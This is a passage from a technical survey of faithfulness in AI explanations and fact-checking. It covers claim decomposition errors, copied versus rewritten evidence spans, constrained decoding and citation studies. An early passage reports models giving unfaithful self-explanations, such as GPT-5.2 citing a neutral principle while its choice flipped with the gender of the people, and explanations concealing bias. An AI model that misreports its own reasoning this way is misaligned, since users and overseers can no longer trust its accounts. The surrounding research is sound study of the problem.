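If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about it.

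But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) also reports explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and others that misstated which medical evidence had affected an answer.

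Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness in free text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can respond differently each time. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) checked how often each measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Measures that give a continuous score did better than those that give only a yes or no.

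These studies mostly concern explanations of a single overall answer, so they don't settle whether copied or rewritten atoms are more faithful. But the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues would work for both. A researcher could show people the atoms behind the Ottawa Sun verdict, change 1988 to 1998 in the premise, and ask them to predict the new label. If the 1988 purchase decided the answer, they should expect the contradiction to disappear. The researcher could then compare their predictions with the system's new answer.

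## Errors that rewriting introduces

A generated fact can determine a verdict and still misstate the text it came from. Besides inventing details, which is the usual concern, a generator can drop a reason, pick the wrong reading of an ambiguous phrase, or correct a mistake that the fact-checker was supposed to find. The examples below come from Metropolitansky and Larson, Huang's *DecMetrics*, and *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), which studies how splitting claims affects fact-checking.

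| Error | Source text | Generated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Added content | The Curiosity rover has advanced instruments | NASA's Curiosity rover has advanced instruments |
| Silent correction | A wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty | Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949 (the right date) |
| Omission | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas because Imran Khan had criticised Macron | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas |
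| Wrong reading | "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi" | Ryo Taniguchi announced the project (Taniguchi may instead have created it) |
| Splitting what belongs together | North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean | North America surrounds the Arctic Ocean |

The added word "NASA" is accurate, so it does no harm when checking only whether the fact is correct, but it matters when checking whether this text supports a statement about NASA. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the two most common causes of unsupported claims were outside knowledge, as here, and faulty inference. In one example of faulty inference, the text described the Eiffel Tower as the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair and mentioned that some critics disliked it, and the generated claim placed those critics at the fair.

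Silent correction is worse for a fact-checker because it replaces a false statement with a true one. In an extreme case from Hu and colleagues, a text claimed that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The decomposer wrote four facts, each denying that one of the men had founded one of the institutions. A good verifier would confirm all four, so the false claim would pass. Stronger models may be more prone to this error because they recognise more mistakes, though they also follow instructions better.

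Omission can have the same effect. Another text claimed that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The resulting list of facts omitted this accusation but included "Other countries have proved something", which is impossible to refute.

### Splitting "and", "or" and "if"

Pommeret and colleagues let a decomposer assert part of a statement only if the part contains less information than the whole. The decomposer can therefore split a statement at "and" but not at "or". For example, "The police arrested the driver" contains more information than "The police arrested the driver or the passenger".

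The same reasoning applies to "if". Logicians treat "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as equivalent to "The artist did not sleep, or the actor ran". This is false only when the artist slept and the actor did not run, so it is true in three of the four possible situations and contains 0.42 bits. "The artist slept" and "The actor ran" are each true in two of the four and contain 1 bit each, more than the whole sentence, so a decomposer must not assert either one separately.

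Pommeret and colleagues prove that, under this definition, a statement is atomic exactly when it consists of simple statements or their negations joined only by "or". For example, "The cat is in the kitchen, and the dog is in the garden or the hall" has two atoms, because "the dog is in the garden or the hall" counts as one.

The proof applies to logical formulas, but in English "and" does not always join separate claims. In the Arctic Ocean example, the continents surround the ocean only together, so splitting the sentence into one claim per continent produces three false statements.

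The test also detects only additions. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a text that says music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. One extractor wrote "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". Neither sentence adds anything to the text, but the list no longer connects music to dopamine.

### Measuring support and coverage

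Hosseini and colleagues use an NLI model to measure additions and omissions separately. Let t be a text with n sentences, s₁ to sₙ, let q₁ to qₖ be the generated facts, and let Q be all the facts joined into one text. NLI(premise, hypothesis) is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premise entails the hypothesis.

Precision = (1/k) Σᵢ NLI(t, qᵢ)

Recall = (1/n) Σⱼ NLI(Q, sⱼ)

Precision falls when a fact adds or changes information, and recall falls when the facts leave information out. Suppose a generator writes four facts from a two-sentence text. If the text entails three of the facts with a score of 1 and the fourth with a score of 0, precision is 75 per cent. If the facts together entail one sentence with a score of 1 and the other with a score of 0.2, recall is 60 per cent.

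Prompted models mostly failed on recall. Gemini Pro's precision was between 99 and 100 per cent on news, Reddit answers and Amazon reviews, but its recall was 93, 83 and 63 per cent respectively. The larger Gemini Ultra had even lower recall on the Amazon reviews, and its precision on them was only 85 per cent. The small models trained for the task scored at least 96 per cent on both measures in all three datasets.

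A program that copies every sentence unchanged would score 100 per cent on both, so these measures don't show whether a text has been split at all. Hosseini and colleagues therefore also compare the generated facts with facts written by people. For a human fact p and a generated fact q, the score is

min(NLI(p, q), NLI(q, p))

The entailment from p to q fails if q contains too much, and the reverse fails if q lacks context. On the news data, unsplit sentences had an F1 of 20 per cent by this measure, while the best small model had 55 per cent. Even a good list scores fairly low, because two people can split the same sentence differently without either being wrong.

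*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measures support and fine splitting together with DecompScore, the average number of supported facts that a decomposer produces per passage. A language model compares each fact with the sentence it came from to see whether that sentence supports it.

"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" compares prompts for splitting text into facts, using biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. It scores each prompt by the average number of facts per biography that the original text supports. The paper's own prompt scored highest, at 42.3. It contained worked examples based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which each fact gives a property of one thing or a relation between two. FActScore's prompt scored about 32 and WiCE's scored 20.0. WiCE's prompt produced only 0.2 unsupported facts per biography,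 but it split the text less finely. The paper's prompt produced 43.5 facts per biography, of which 1.2, or about 3 per cent, were unsupported.

Counting facts rewards repetition. Huang points out that a model could raise its score by paraphrasing the same fact over and over, and proposes a measure called semantic entropy to detect this. It puts facts that entail one another into the same group C and calculates

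−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of facts in that group. Four versions of one fact score 0, and four unrelated facts score 1.39 (using natural logarithms). But nonsense also scores well. Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, had by far the highest entropy in Huang's test, at 2.62, although the source supported only 10.8 per cent of its facts. The measure is useful only alongside support and coverage.

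### How a decomposer changes a text's score

FActScore rates a biography by the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. Wanner and colleagues found that the same biographies received different scores depending on which decomposer split them.

A decomposer can change a sentence's score by splitting some claims more finely than others. Suppose a sentence contains one true claim and one false one, which gives a score of 50 per cent. If the decomposer splits the true claim into three facts and leaves the false one whole, the score rises to 75 per cent, although the sentence has not changed.

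The decomposer's own mistakes also affect the score. If the decomposer invents a fact that Wikipedia does not support, the score falls as if the model that wrote the biography had made the error. Wanner and colleagues removed every fact that its source sentence did not support and recalculated the scores. The score rose in 80 of 84 comparisons and never fell by more than 0.2 points.

The least reliable method used a grammatical parser to extract pieces of a sentence and GPT-3.5 to turn them into fluent prose. Only 86 per cent of the resulting facts had support. From a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's two degrees, this method produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

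Wanner and colleagues recommend this filter for every decomposer. It's a sensible precaution, but it can't restore an error that the decomposer has silently corrected. If a biography gives the wrong birth date and the decomposer writes the right one, the filter removes the corrected fact because the sentence does not support it. The wrong date is still missing from the list of facts, so nobody checks it and the biography's score remains too high.

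### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson designed their extractor, Claimify, to avoid guessing at ambiguous text. It processes an answer to a question in four stages:

1. **Sentence splitting.** A program splits the answer into sentences and collects the surrounding sentences as context.
2. **Selection.** A language model decides whether each sentence contains anything that someone could verify. It drops sentences that don't, and removes opinions and other uncheckable parts from the rest.
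3. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows two readings. It picks a reading only if readers would probably agree on it from the context. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
4. **Decomposition.** The model writes self-contained claims and puts context that it has inferred in brackets.

The model runs the second and third stages three times for each sentence, and the sentence moves on only if it passes at least two of the runs.

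One example in the Claimify paper is a sentence that credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, A and B. The sentence could mean that both companies made progress in both areas or that each made progress in one. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading, so Claimify can go on to extract claims. If the context only calls both companies environmental pioneers, Claimify discards the sentence.

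Metropolitansky and Larson excluded 9 per cent of sentences from their coverage test. Most of these, 8 per cent of the total, were unusable, such as headings and references. Only about 1 per cent of all sentences were excluded because their ambiguity could not be resolved.

The Claimify paper compares Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to run all four. Coverage here means the share of verifiable information in an answer that appears in the extracted claims.

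| Extractor | Claims judged | Entailed by the source (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2 | 56.1 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6 | 87.4 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Claimify and VeriScore did not differ significantly in accuracy, but VeriScore missed 44 per cent of the verifiable information. DnD missed the least but produced about 3,000 unsupported claims. An extractor can look reliable because it extracts little, so accuracy is hard to interpret without coverage.

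These results depend on the judge. Metropolitansky and Larson first tried an off-the-shelf NLI model and compared its labels with their own on 80 claims. When the premise was only the source sentence, the model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims. One of these claims was that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The source sentence referred to the language only as "it", so the model labeled the claim neutral, although the previous sentence named the language. Adding the question and the context to the premise reduced the disagreements to 12, but the premise was then often too long for the model, which also did poorly on claims that combined several parts of the context.

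GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same claims, disagreed on only five of the 80, so the researchers used it for the full comparison. But in three of those five cases it had accepted an unsupported claim, including the one about NASA's rover. Those three are almost 4 per cent of the sample, more than the 1 per cent of Claimify's claims that GPT-4o found unsupported. Claimify's true rate may therefore be higher, but the sample is too small to tell by how much. GPT-4o also wrote the claims it judged, so it may have missed its own typical mistakes.

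Missing context was a bigger problem than unsupported claims. Metropolitansky and Larson took claims that the source entailed, rewrote each with as much context as possible, and searched for evidence on both versions. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5 per cent of Claimify's claims and for 12 to 13 per cent of the other extractors'. Some of these changes must come from the search itself, since a longer claim retrieves different pages and is harder to confirm in full.

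### Effects on fact-checking

Hu and colleagues looked at cases in which a verifier judged a whole text correctly but the split version led to the wrong verdict. They sorted the decomposition errors into four categories:

- **Omission of context**, as in the hydroxychloroquine example.
- **Ambiguity.** A sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium became, among other facts, "The bacterium was discovered in 1882".
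- **Over-decomposition**, which means repeated or pointless facts. ChatGPT's answer about a Russian fighter jet produced "I am an AI language model".
- **Alteration of the original meaning**, as in the World Bank example.

GPT-4o then labelled the errors in a larger set and agreed with human reviewers on 83 of 100 cases. FActScore's prompt, which is designed to produce very small facts, mostly split claims too finely. VeriScore's prompt, which extracts only verifiable claims, more often left out context. Splitting a claim that was already short tended to make it ambiguous or change its meaning.

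The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for two of the datasets. AlignScore is the weakest of the three verifiers and GPT-4o-mini the strongest.

| Text | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
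| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting tends to help with long texts and weak verifiers, and it can do real damage with short texts and strong ones. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off:

Accuracy without splitting = A(k₀) × (1 − r)

Accuracy with splitting = A(k₁) × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

A(k₀) is the verifier's accuracy on the full text, and A(k₁) is its accuracy on the simpler facts. D is the error that the decomposer introduces. The search for evidence sometimes introduces error too, which is r for one search and R for the searches on all the facts together.

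As a hypothetical example, suppose r is 0.05, D is 0.10 and R is 0.15. If a weak verifier's accuracy rises from 0.70 on full texts to 0.90 on facts, splitting improves the result from 0.67 to 0.69. If a strong verifier's accuracy rises only from 0.85 to 0.92, splitting lowers the result from 0.81 to 0.70. Hu and colleagues did not measure D and R separately, so the formula can be used to explain the pattern but not to predict the size of a loss.

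In a test of how much splitting is too much, GPT-4o had to divide texts into an exact number of facts, from two to nine. For texts with a single claim, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine facts. For texts with nine claims, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six facts and fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Many of the errors can be fixed. After a model used a description of the error categories to revise the facts from FActScore's prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 per cent, higher than without any splitting. On short political claims, accuracy rose by only half a point. The revising model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so part of the gain may come from splitting fewer texts rather than splitting them better.

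### How common the errors are now

The best evidence on a recent model comes from medicine. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to split into facts the conclusions of medical reviews and similar conclusions written by AI systems. Further steps add missing references and conditions and remove irrelevant or repeated facts. A smaller model handles most of these steps, which helps reduce the cost from $0.35 to $0.13 per conclusion.

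Two doctors checked 469 facts drawn from 200 sentences. They judged 96.4 per cent of the facts faithful to the source and 96.0 per cent self-contained. The facts covered the full content of 98.0 per cent of the sentences and were free of repetition for 90.5 per cent. I trust these figures more than the 99 per cent for Claimify because they come from human judges.

Results for Gemini 3 Pro are harder to interpret because they measure shared words, not errors. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's facts with human-written facts for 635 sentences from answers about videos. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 81.8 per cent, less than a point above the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the human fact is "The Ottawa Sun was bought in 1988", a version with the year changed to 1998 still scores 86 per cent, while the accurate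 paraphrase "The paper changed hands in 1988" scores only 46 per cent.

The comparison is more useful for choosing a procedure. Gemini 3 Pro did best when it worked through one sentence at a time and added missing context in a separate step. Doing both steps at once lowered the score to 78.8. The model also had to copy each sentence's citations unchanged to every fact from that sentence, and did so correctly in only 86.4 per cent of cases.

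With a capable model and a careful procedure, roughly one to four facts in a hundred contain something the source does not support. Weaker models make this error much more often. In Huang's test, the source supported only 80 per cent of the facts from Mistral-NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model.

Missing context is at least as common as invented information. The doctors found slightly more incomplete facts than unfaithful ones, and the hand check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* also found more unclear claims than factual errors. Omission rates vary most, from 2 per cent of sentences with GPT-5.1 to 44 per cent of verifiable information with VeriScore. They depend heavily on the instructions, since VeriScore and Claimify used the same model but omitted different amounts.

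Invented facts are easier to catch than omitted ones, because a second model can compare each fact with its source sentence, whereas the list of facts doesn't show what is missing. Even so, a decomposer's rare inventions add up over the many facts in a long document, just as a verifier's mistakes do.

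## Errors that copying leaves or creates

A copied span contains only words from the source, but it can still state something the source does not when the extractor leaves out words that change the span's meaning. In these constructed examples, none of the texts entails the span next to it.

| What is lost | Source text | Copied span |
|---|---|---|
| A denial | The company denied that it had sold the data | it had sold the data |
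| A condition | If the buyer misses a payment, the seller keeps the deposit | the seller keeps the deposit |
| A "may" | It may be that the drug damages the liver | the drug damages the liver |
| An attribution | Her opponent said that the mayor took bribes | the mayor took bribes |

Suppose the hypothesis is "The company sold the data". The correct label is neutral, because a denial can be true or false. A verifier that reads only the copied span will choose entailment, and the premise rule then returns entailment as the answer. Searching the source for the span won't reveal the mistake, since the span appears there verbatim. JEDI may still avoid the wrong label, since its span vectors carry some of the surrounding context.

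An extractor can't determine from grammar alone where it is safe to cut. "The company admitted that it had sold the data" and "The company denied that it had sold the data" have the same structure, but because of the verb's meaning, only the first entails the span "it had sold the data".

A method that can skip words, as the PROPSEGMENT annotators could, can separate Alice's trip to the zoo from Bob's, but it might also drop a "may" or a "not". In "The drug may damage the liver", a continuous span from "The drug" to "the liver" has to include "may", while a method that skips words could leave it out.

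This problem is older than generative models. *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction* (Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues, 2012) describes programs that, given the sentence "Early astronomers believed that the earth is the center of the universe", extracted the claim about the earth as a fact. The paper's own system, OLLIE, also recorded that the astronomers believed the claim.

A verifier can check whether the full source entails each span, but it can make the same mistake. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on the HANS dataset, which includes sentences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". BERT recognised 49 per cent of the time that such a sentence does not entail the clause after "if", but it never recognised this for the other clause. DeBERTa-large does much better on HANS as a whole, so newer verifiers should catch more of these errors.

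The span "it had sold the data" also has a pronoun with no referent. If the source mentions two companies, a reader may blame the wrong one. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which collects evidence from fact-checking articles, warns that such pronouns make copied sentences hard to reuse and provides a rewritten version of each sentence.

### How often copied text misleads

The main measurement comes from *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), which examined 1,600 news summaries that 16 extractive systems had produced from 100 articles. Two annotators checked each summary and settled most disagreements by discussion. The researchers counted a selection as misleading only if both annotators reported it, because that judgement is more subjective. They found at least one of five types of problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3 per cent.

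| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "they" or "that" refers to something different than in the article | 3.9 |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4 |
| Incorrect discourse | A sentence or clause seems to connect to text it has nothing to do with | 1.1 |
| Incomplete discourse | A sentence or clause lacks the neighbouring text it needs | 10.7 |
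| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9 |

One article reports that most people who try to climb Mount Everest fail to reach the top but leave thousands of pounds of trash. The next sentence begins "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the one about the army but left out the words about trash in between, so in its summary the army seems to be collecting waste because climbers fail. Another system, which copied clauses, put "to clean up the trash" after "More than 200 climbers have died". This suggests that they died while cleaning, but they died trying to climb the mountain.

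The 30.3 per cent figure is based on a broad definition of unfaithfulness. Only the two "incorrect" types produce claims that the article does not entail, and together they affect at most 5 per cent of summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30 per cent of abstractive summaries from the same news dataset were not entailed by their sources. By this stricter standard, extractive summaries were much more faithful than the abstractive summaries of the time.

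Two of the 16 systems, called "oracles", account for 167 of the 578 problems in the table. They choose the passages that best match a summary written by a person, so nobody could use them on a new article that doesn't have one. The system with the fewest problems, 5 in 100 summaries, copied the first three sentences of each article, which usually belong together.

These were older summarisers that copied whole sentences or clauses and joined them into a text, so the percentages don't apply directly to fact spans. False connections between neighbouring passages should matter less in atomic inference, because the verifier judges each span separately, but they can still mislead a person who reads the spans as a list. Missing referents and context are also problems for fact spans, and probably become more common as spans get shorter. The oracle that copied sentences had 63 problems in 100 summaries,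 while the one that copied clauses had 104.

Copying short spans can also create errors within a sentence, like those in the constructed examples. One article said that early news reports had called the Busby girls the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, then corrected them. The clause-copying oracle kept only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues classify this as incomplete discourse because "born in the U.S." is missing. But the copied clause also omits the attribution to early reports, so the summary states as fact a claim that the article corrected.

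Automatic checks for unfaithful summaries missed most of these problems. Three of the four checks that Zhang and colleagues tried had little or no correlation with the annotators' judgments. One of the three, FactCC, was trained on data in which every source sentence counts as faithful.

### Selecting the wrong evidence

A complete and accurate span can still be the wrong one to show. In another of the summaries, football players and professional wrestlers compete to eat the most steak, and the last sentence gives the winning total as more than 13 pounds. The system left out the winner, a 124-pound woman. Every sentence is a correct copy, but a reader would probably conclude that a player or wrestler won.

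In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) directly measured selection in their system, which answers questions about research papers only with passages copied from those papers. They paired 20 questions with five passages each and marked the words that helped to answer the question. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained nothing relevant.

| Extractor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
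|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder, 150 million parameters | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, the best language model tested | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, asked for whole paragraphs | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

Even the best extractor found less than half of the words the researchers had marked (recall), and about two thirds of the words it extracted were marked (precision). Its answers contain no invented words, but they can still leave out the evidence or present something irrelevant as evidence.

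Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35 passages, so it must have returned text as evidence for at least 18 of the irrelevant ones. One question was how many training examples remained after downsampling in a study of hate speech detection. The passage gave many statistics about a dataset but did not mention downsampling. Several systems copied some of these statistics anyway, and a reader could easily mistake them for the answer.

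Some of the low scores reflect disagreement between people about what counts as evidence, rather than mistakes by the extractors. For the same question, the researchers reduced one passage of 4,700 characters to a single sentence of 92 characters but kept 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another. They marked the passages themselves and did not measure how well they agreed. The test is also small, so I trust the general level of the scores more than the ranking.

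Quotations can also be too short to fully support a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 language models 222 medical questions and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1 per cent. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 per cent.

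Most of the other claims had partial support. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation confirmed only the dose and the purpose, not the week. The missing evidence was often in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When another model searched those sections, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 per cent. The main fault was therefore the choice of quotations, although the judge in this test was also a language model.

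### When a model doesn't copy exactly

A generative model writes a quotation one token at a time, like any other text, so it can change the words in ways that an encoder that marks positions can't. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, note that generative models tend to fix typos, change capital letters and even correct false statements while copying. In fact-checking, that last change is the silent correction described earlier, and the quotation marks make it harder to notice.

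Copying accuracy varies widely between models. In the medical test, Claude Opus 5 copied correctly in 100.0 per cent of its citations and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 69.0 per cent. The type of text seems to matter too. GPT-5.4 reached 97.4 per cent on the guidelines. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), it reached only 46.9 per cent when quoting parents from Chinese interview transcripts, or 59.4 per cent ignoring punctuation. That test used only ten transcripts, but the gap is a reason to test copying on the kind of text a system will process.

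String matching is the simplest safeguard. A program searches the source for the quotation and rejects it if there is no match. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also accept small differences in formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. An ellipsis can hide a word that reverses the meaning, as when "The drug is … recommended for children" comes from a sentence that says "not recommended".

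Looser matching can miss serious errors. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) counts a quotation as "exact" if its similarity to a passage is at least 80 per cent. If the passage is "it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988", a quotation that changes the year to 1998 differs in one of 68 characters and scores 98.5 per cent. The measure can also reject a perfect quotation, because it compares the quotation with the whole passage. If the same 68 characters came from a passage of 500, an exact copy would score at most 24 per cent.

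Even an exact match may not identify which part of the source the model was citing. If "in 1988" appears twice, the program can't determine which occurrence is the evidence.

Token classification avoids both problems. An encoder labels each token as part of a span or not, and a program cuts the span out of the original text by its position. This guarantees that the words come from the source, as does JEDI's span extraction, but it doesn't improve the choice of span. These encoders also usually need training for each task. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a small encoder trained on general questions, on a set of medical questions. Of its spans, 99.6 per cent were exact copies, but only 2.2 per cent exactly matched the correct answer.

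### Constrained decoding

**Constrained decoding** lets a generative model write freely but prevents it from changing a quotation. Before each new token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Signé and colleagues' method, CHyD, changes these scores while the model is quoting:

1. The model writes normally until it produces an opening bracket, which starts a quotation.
2. A program looks up which tokens could come next in an index of the source. The quotation so far, plus the new token, must appear somewhere in the source as a continuous stretch.
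3. The program sets the score of every other token to −∞, so its probability is zero. Only the closing bracket remains available as an alternative.
4. When the model produces the closing bracket, it goes back to writing normally.

If l(v) is the model's score for token v, the new score is

l′(v) = l(v) if v continues the copied stretch or closes the bracket, and −∞ otherwise

Once the model has quoted "Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in" from the Ottawa Sun premise, it can continue with "1988" but not "1998".

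Signé and colleagues compared CHyD with free quoting, in which the same models put quotations in brackets without restriction. The table shows average percentages over four sets of questions. An answer counts as correct if the quoted text exactly matches the reference answer.

| Model | Exact copies, free | Exact copies, CHyD | Correct answers, free | Correct answers, CHyD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
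| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9 | 98.5 | 24.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1 | 100.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 |

When models quoted freely, the lowest rate of exact copies was 37.1 per cent, by Mistral-Nemo on medical questions with long source texts. With CHyD, the lowest rate for any model and dataset was 98.1 per cent. The remaining failures seem to occur when the model writes the opening bracket and the first letter of the quotation as a single token, such as "[S", which the program does not detect as the start of a quotation. CHyD also roughly doubled the average time per answer, to about three seconds, and took more than six seconds on the long medical texts.

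The number of correct answers changed much less than the number of exact copies, because the model still chooses what to quote. CHyD would allow the false sentence "Toronto Sun Publishing bought the newspaper [in 1983]", since "in 1983" appears in the premise as the date of the first issue. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover the choice of span.

Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, have the model reproduce the whole source and insert tags around the spans it selects. The position of the tags also shows which occurrence of a repeated phrase the model selected. At each step, the model can only copy the next piece of text or write a valid tag. With this constraint, only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, all because the model never finished its reasoning or its answer. Without it, 34.6 per cent of outputs changed the source text.

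Constrained tagging did not always select better spans. Another approach, in which the model lists its spans with some nearby words so that a program can find them, lost 8.5 per cent of its spans because the nearby words did not match the source. Yet it was more accurate on four of six datasets and about equal on the other two. Constrained tagging missed fewer of the correct spans but often marked too much text. On legal questions, its spans averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the correct answers. Štulc and Drchal warn users that guaranteeing exact wording does not ensure correctness.

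Reproducing the whole source is also slow when a long document contains few relevant spans. On the legal questions, it generated 3.6 times as many tokens as listing the spans did when the models did not reason first. Both forms of constrained decoding need access to the model's token scores, so neither works with a chat service that returns only text. Users of such a service have to check the quotations afterwards by string matching.

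## What readers gain from copied and rewritten explanations

Readers need an explanation to help them find the evidence, understand it, check it in reasonable time and notice when the model is wrong. These goals can conflict, because a clear, convincing explanation may be so easy to read that people skip checking the evidence. A study that only asks which explanation people prefer can therefore give misleading results.

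### Five points between quotation and free writing

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers that range from copied passages to free text. It defines five points on this range by how a sentence u relates to Q, the set of source quotes that u cites. Q ⇒ u means that the quotes entail the sentence, and Q ⇔ u means that the quotes and the sentence entail each other. The examples here are constructed from the Ottawa Sun premise.

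| Point | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is one of the quotes | it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988 |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and u contains every quote word for word | The Ottawa Sun "was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988" |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation, as it was then called, bought the Ottawa Sun in 1988 |
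| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | The Ottawa Sun got a new owner in 1988 |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u, but u may contain others | The Ottawa Sun, which was losing money, got a new owner in 1988 |

JEDI's spans are extractive. FGLR's facts are mostly entailed by the premise, since each restates only part of it, but a fact with an invented detail is abstractive.

The study tested seven systems, including five of the researchers' own, one for each point. For the quoted answers, GPT-4 wrote each answer ten times from source passages, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote these answers for the three more abstractive points, so all five systems relied on the same quotes. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex service looked for citations afterwards. The seventh was the public version of Google Gemini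 in August and September 2024.

The 480 questions were a mix of ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and health questions.

Thirty-one annotators rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3. For each citation, they decided whether the source supported at least one claim in the sentence. They also decided whether each sentence was properly cited, meaning that its cited sources together supported everything in it. The researchers timed this second decision and divided the result by the same annotator's average for quoted sentences, to adjust for reading speed.

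### What rewriting costs the reader

Readers rated the perceived utility of answers from GPT-4 with Vertex more than 200 per cent higher than that of the extractive answers. The rating scale allows a rise of at most 200 per cent, so this figure probably comes from a rescaled score, and its direction matters more than its size. The extractive answers may have scored lower partly because they were long, averaging 236 words, far more than any of the others.

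| System | Words per answer | Properly cited sentences (%) | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85 | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 43 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17 | 1.00 |

The percentages come from the researchers' counts of failures. Their own average for Gemini is slightly lower, at 15 per cent.

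Worledge and colleagues report that the share of properly cited sentences fell by more than 50 per cent between the extractive answers and GPT-4 with Vertex. Rewriting explains only a small part of this drop. Entailed answers, which reword and shorten the quotes without adding claims, were only five points below quoted ones. The large drop occurred when a system wrote first and looked for sources later. Two thirds of the sentences that GPT-4 with Vertex failed to cite properly had no citation at all.

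Checking time is better evidence in favour of copying. Annotators took over 40 per cent longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although both should contain the same information. Sentences by GPT-4 with Vertex took three times as long, perhaps partly because they had more citations. Times also rose when the researchers counted only properly cited sentences, so errors were not the main cause. Entailed answers were much shorter than quoted ones but took about as long or longer to check in full.

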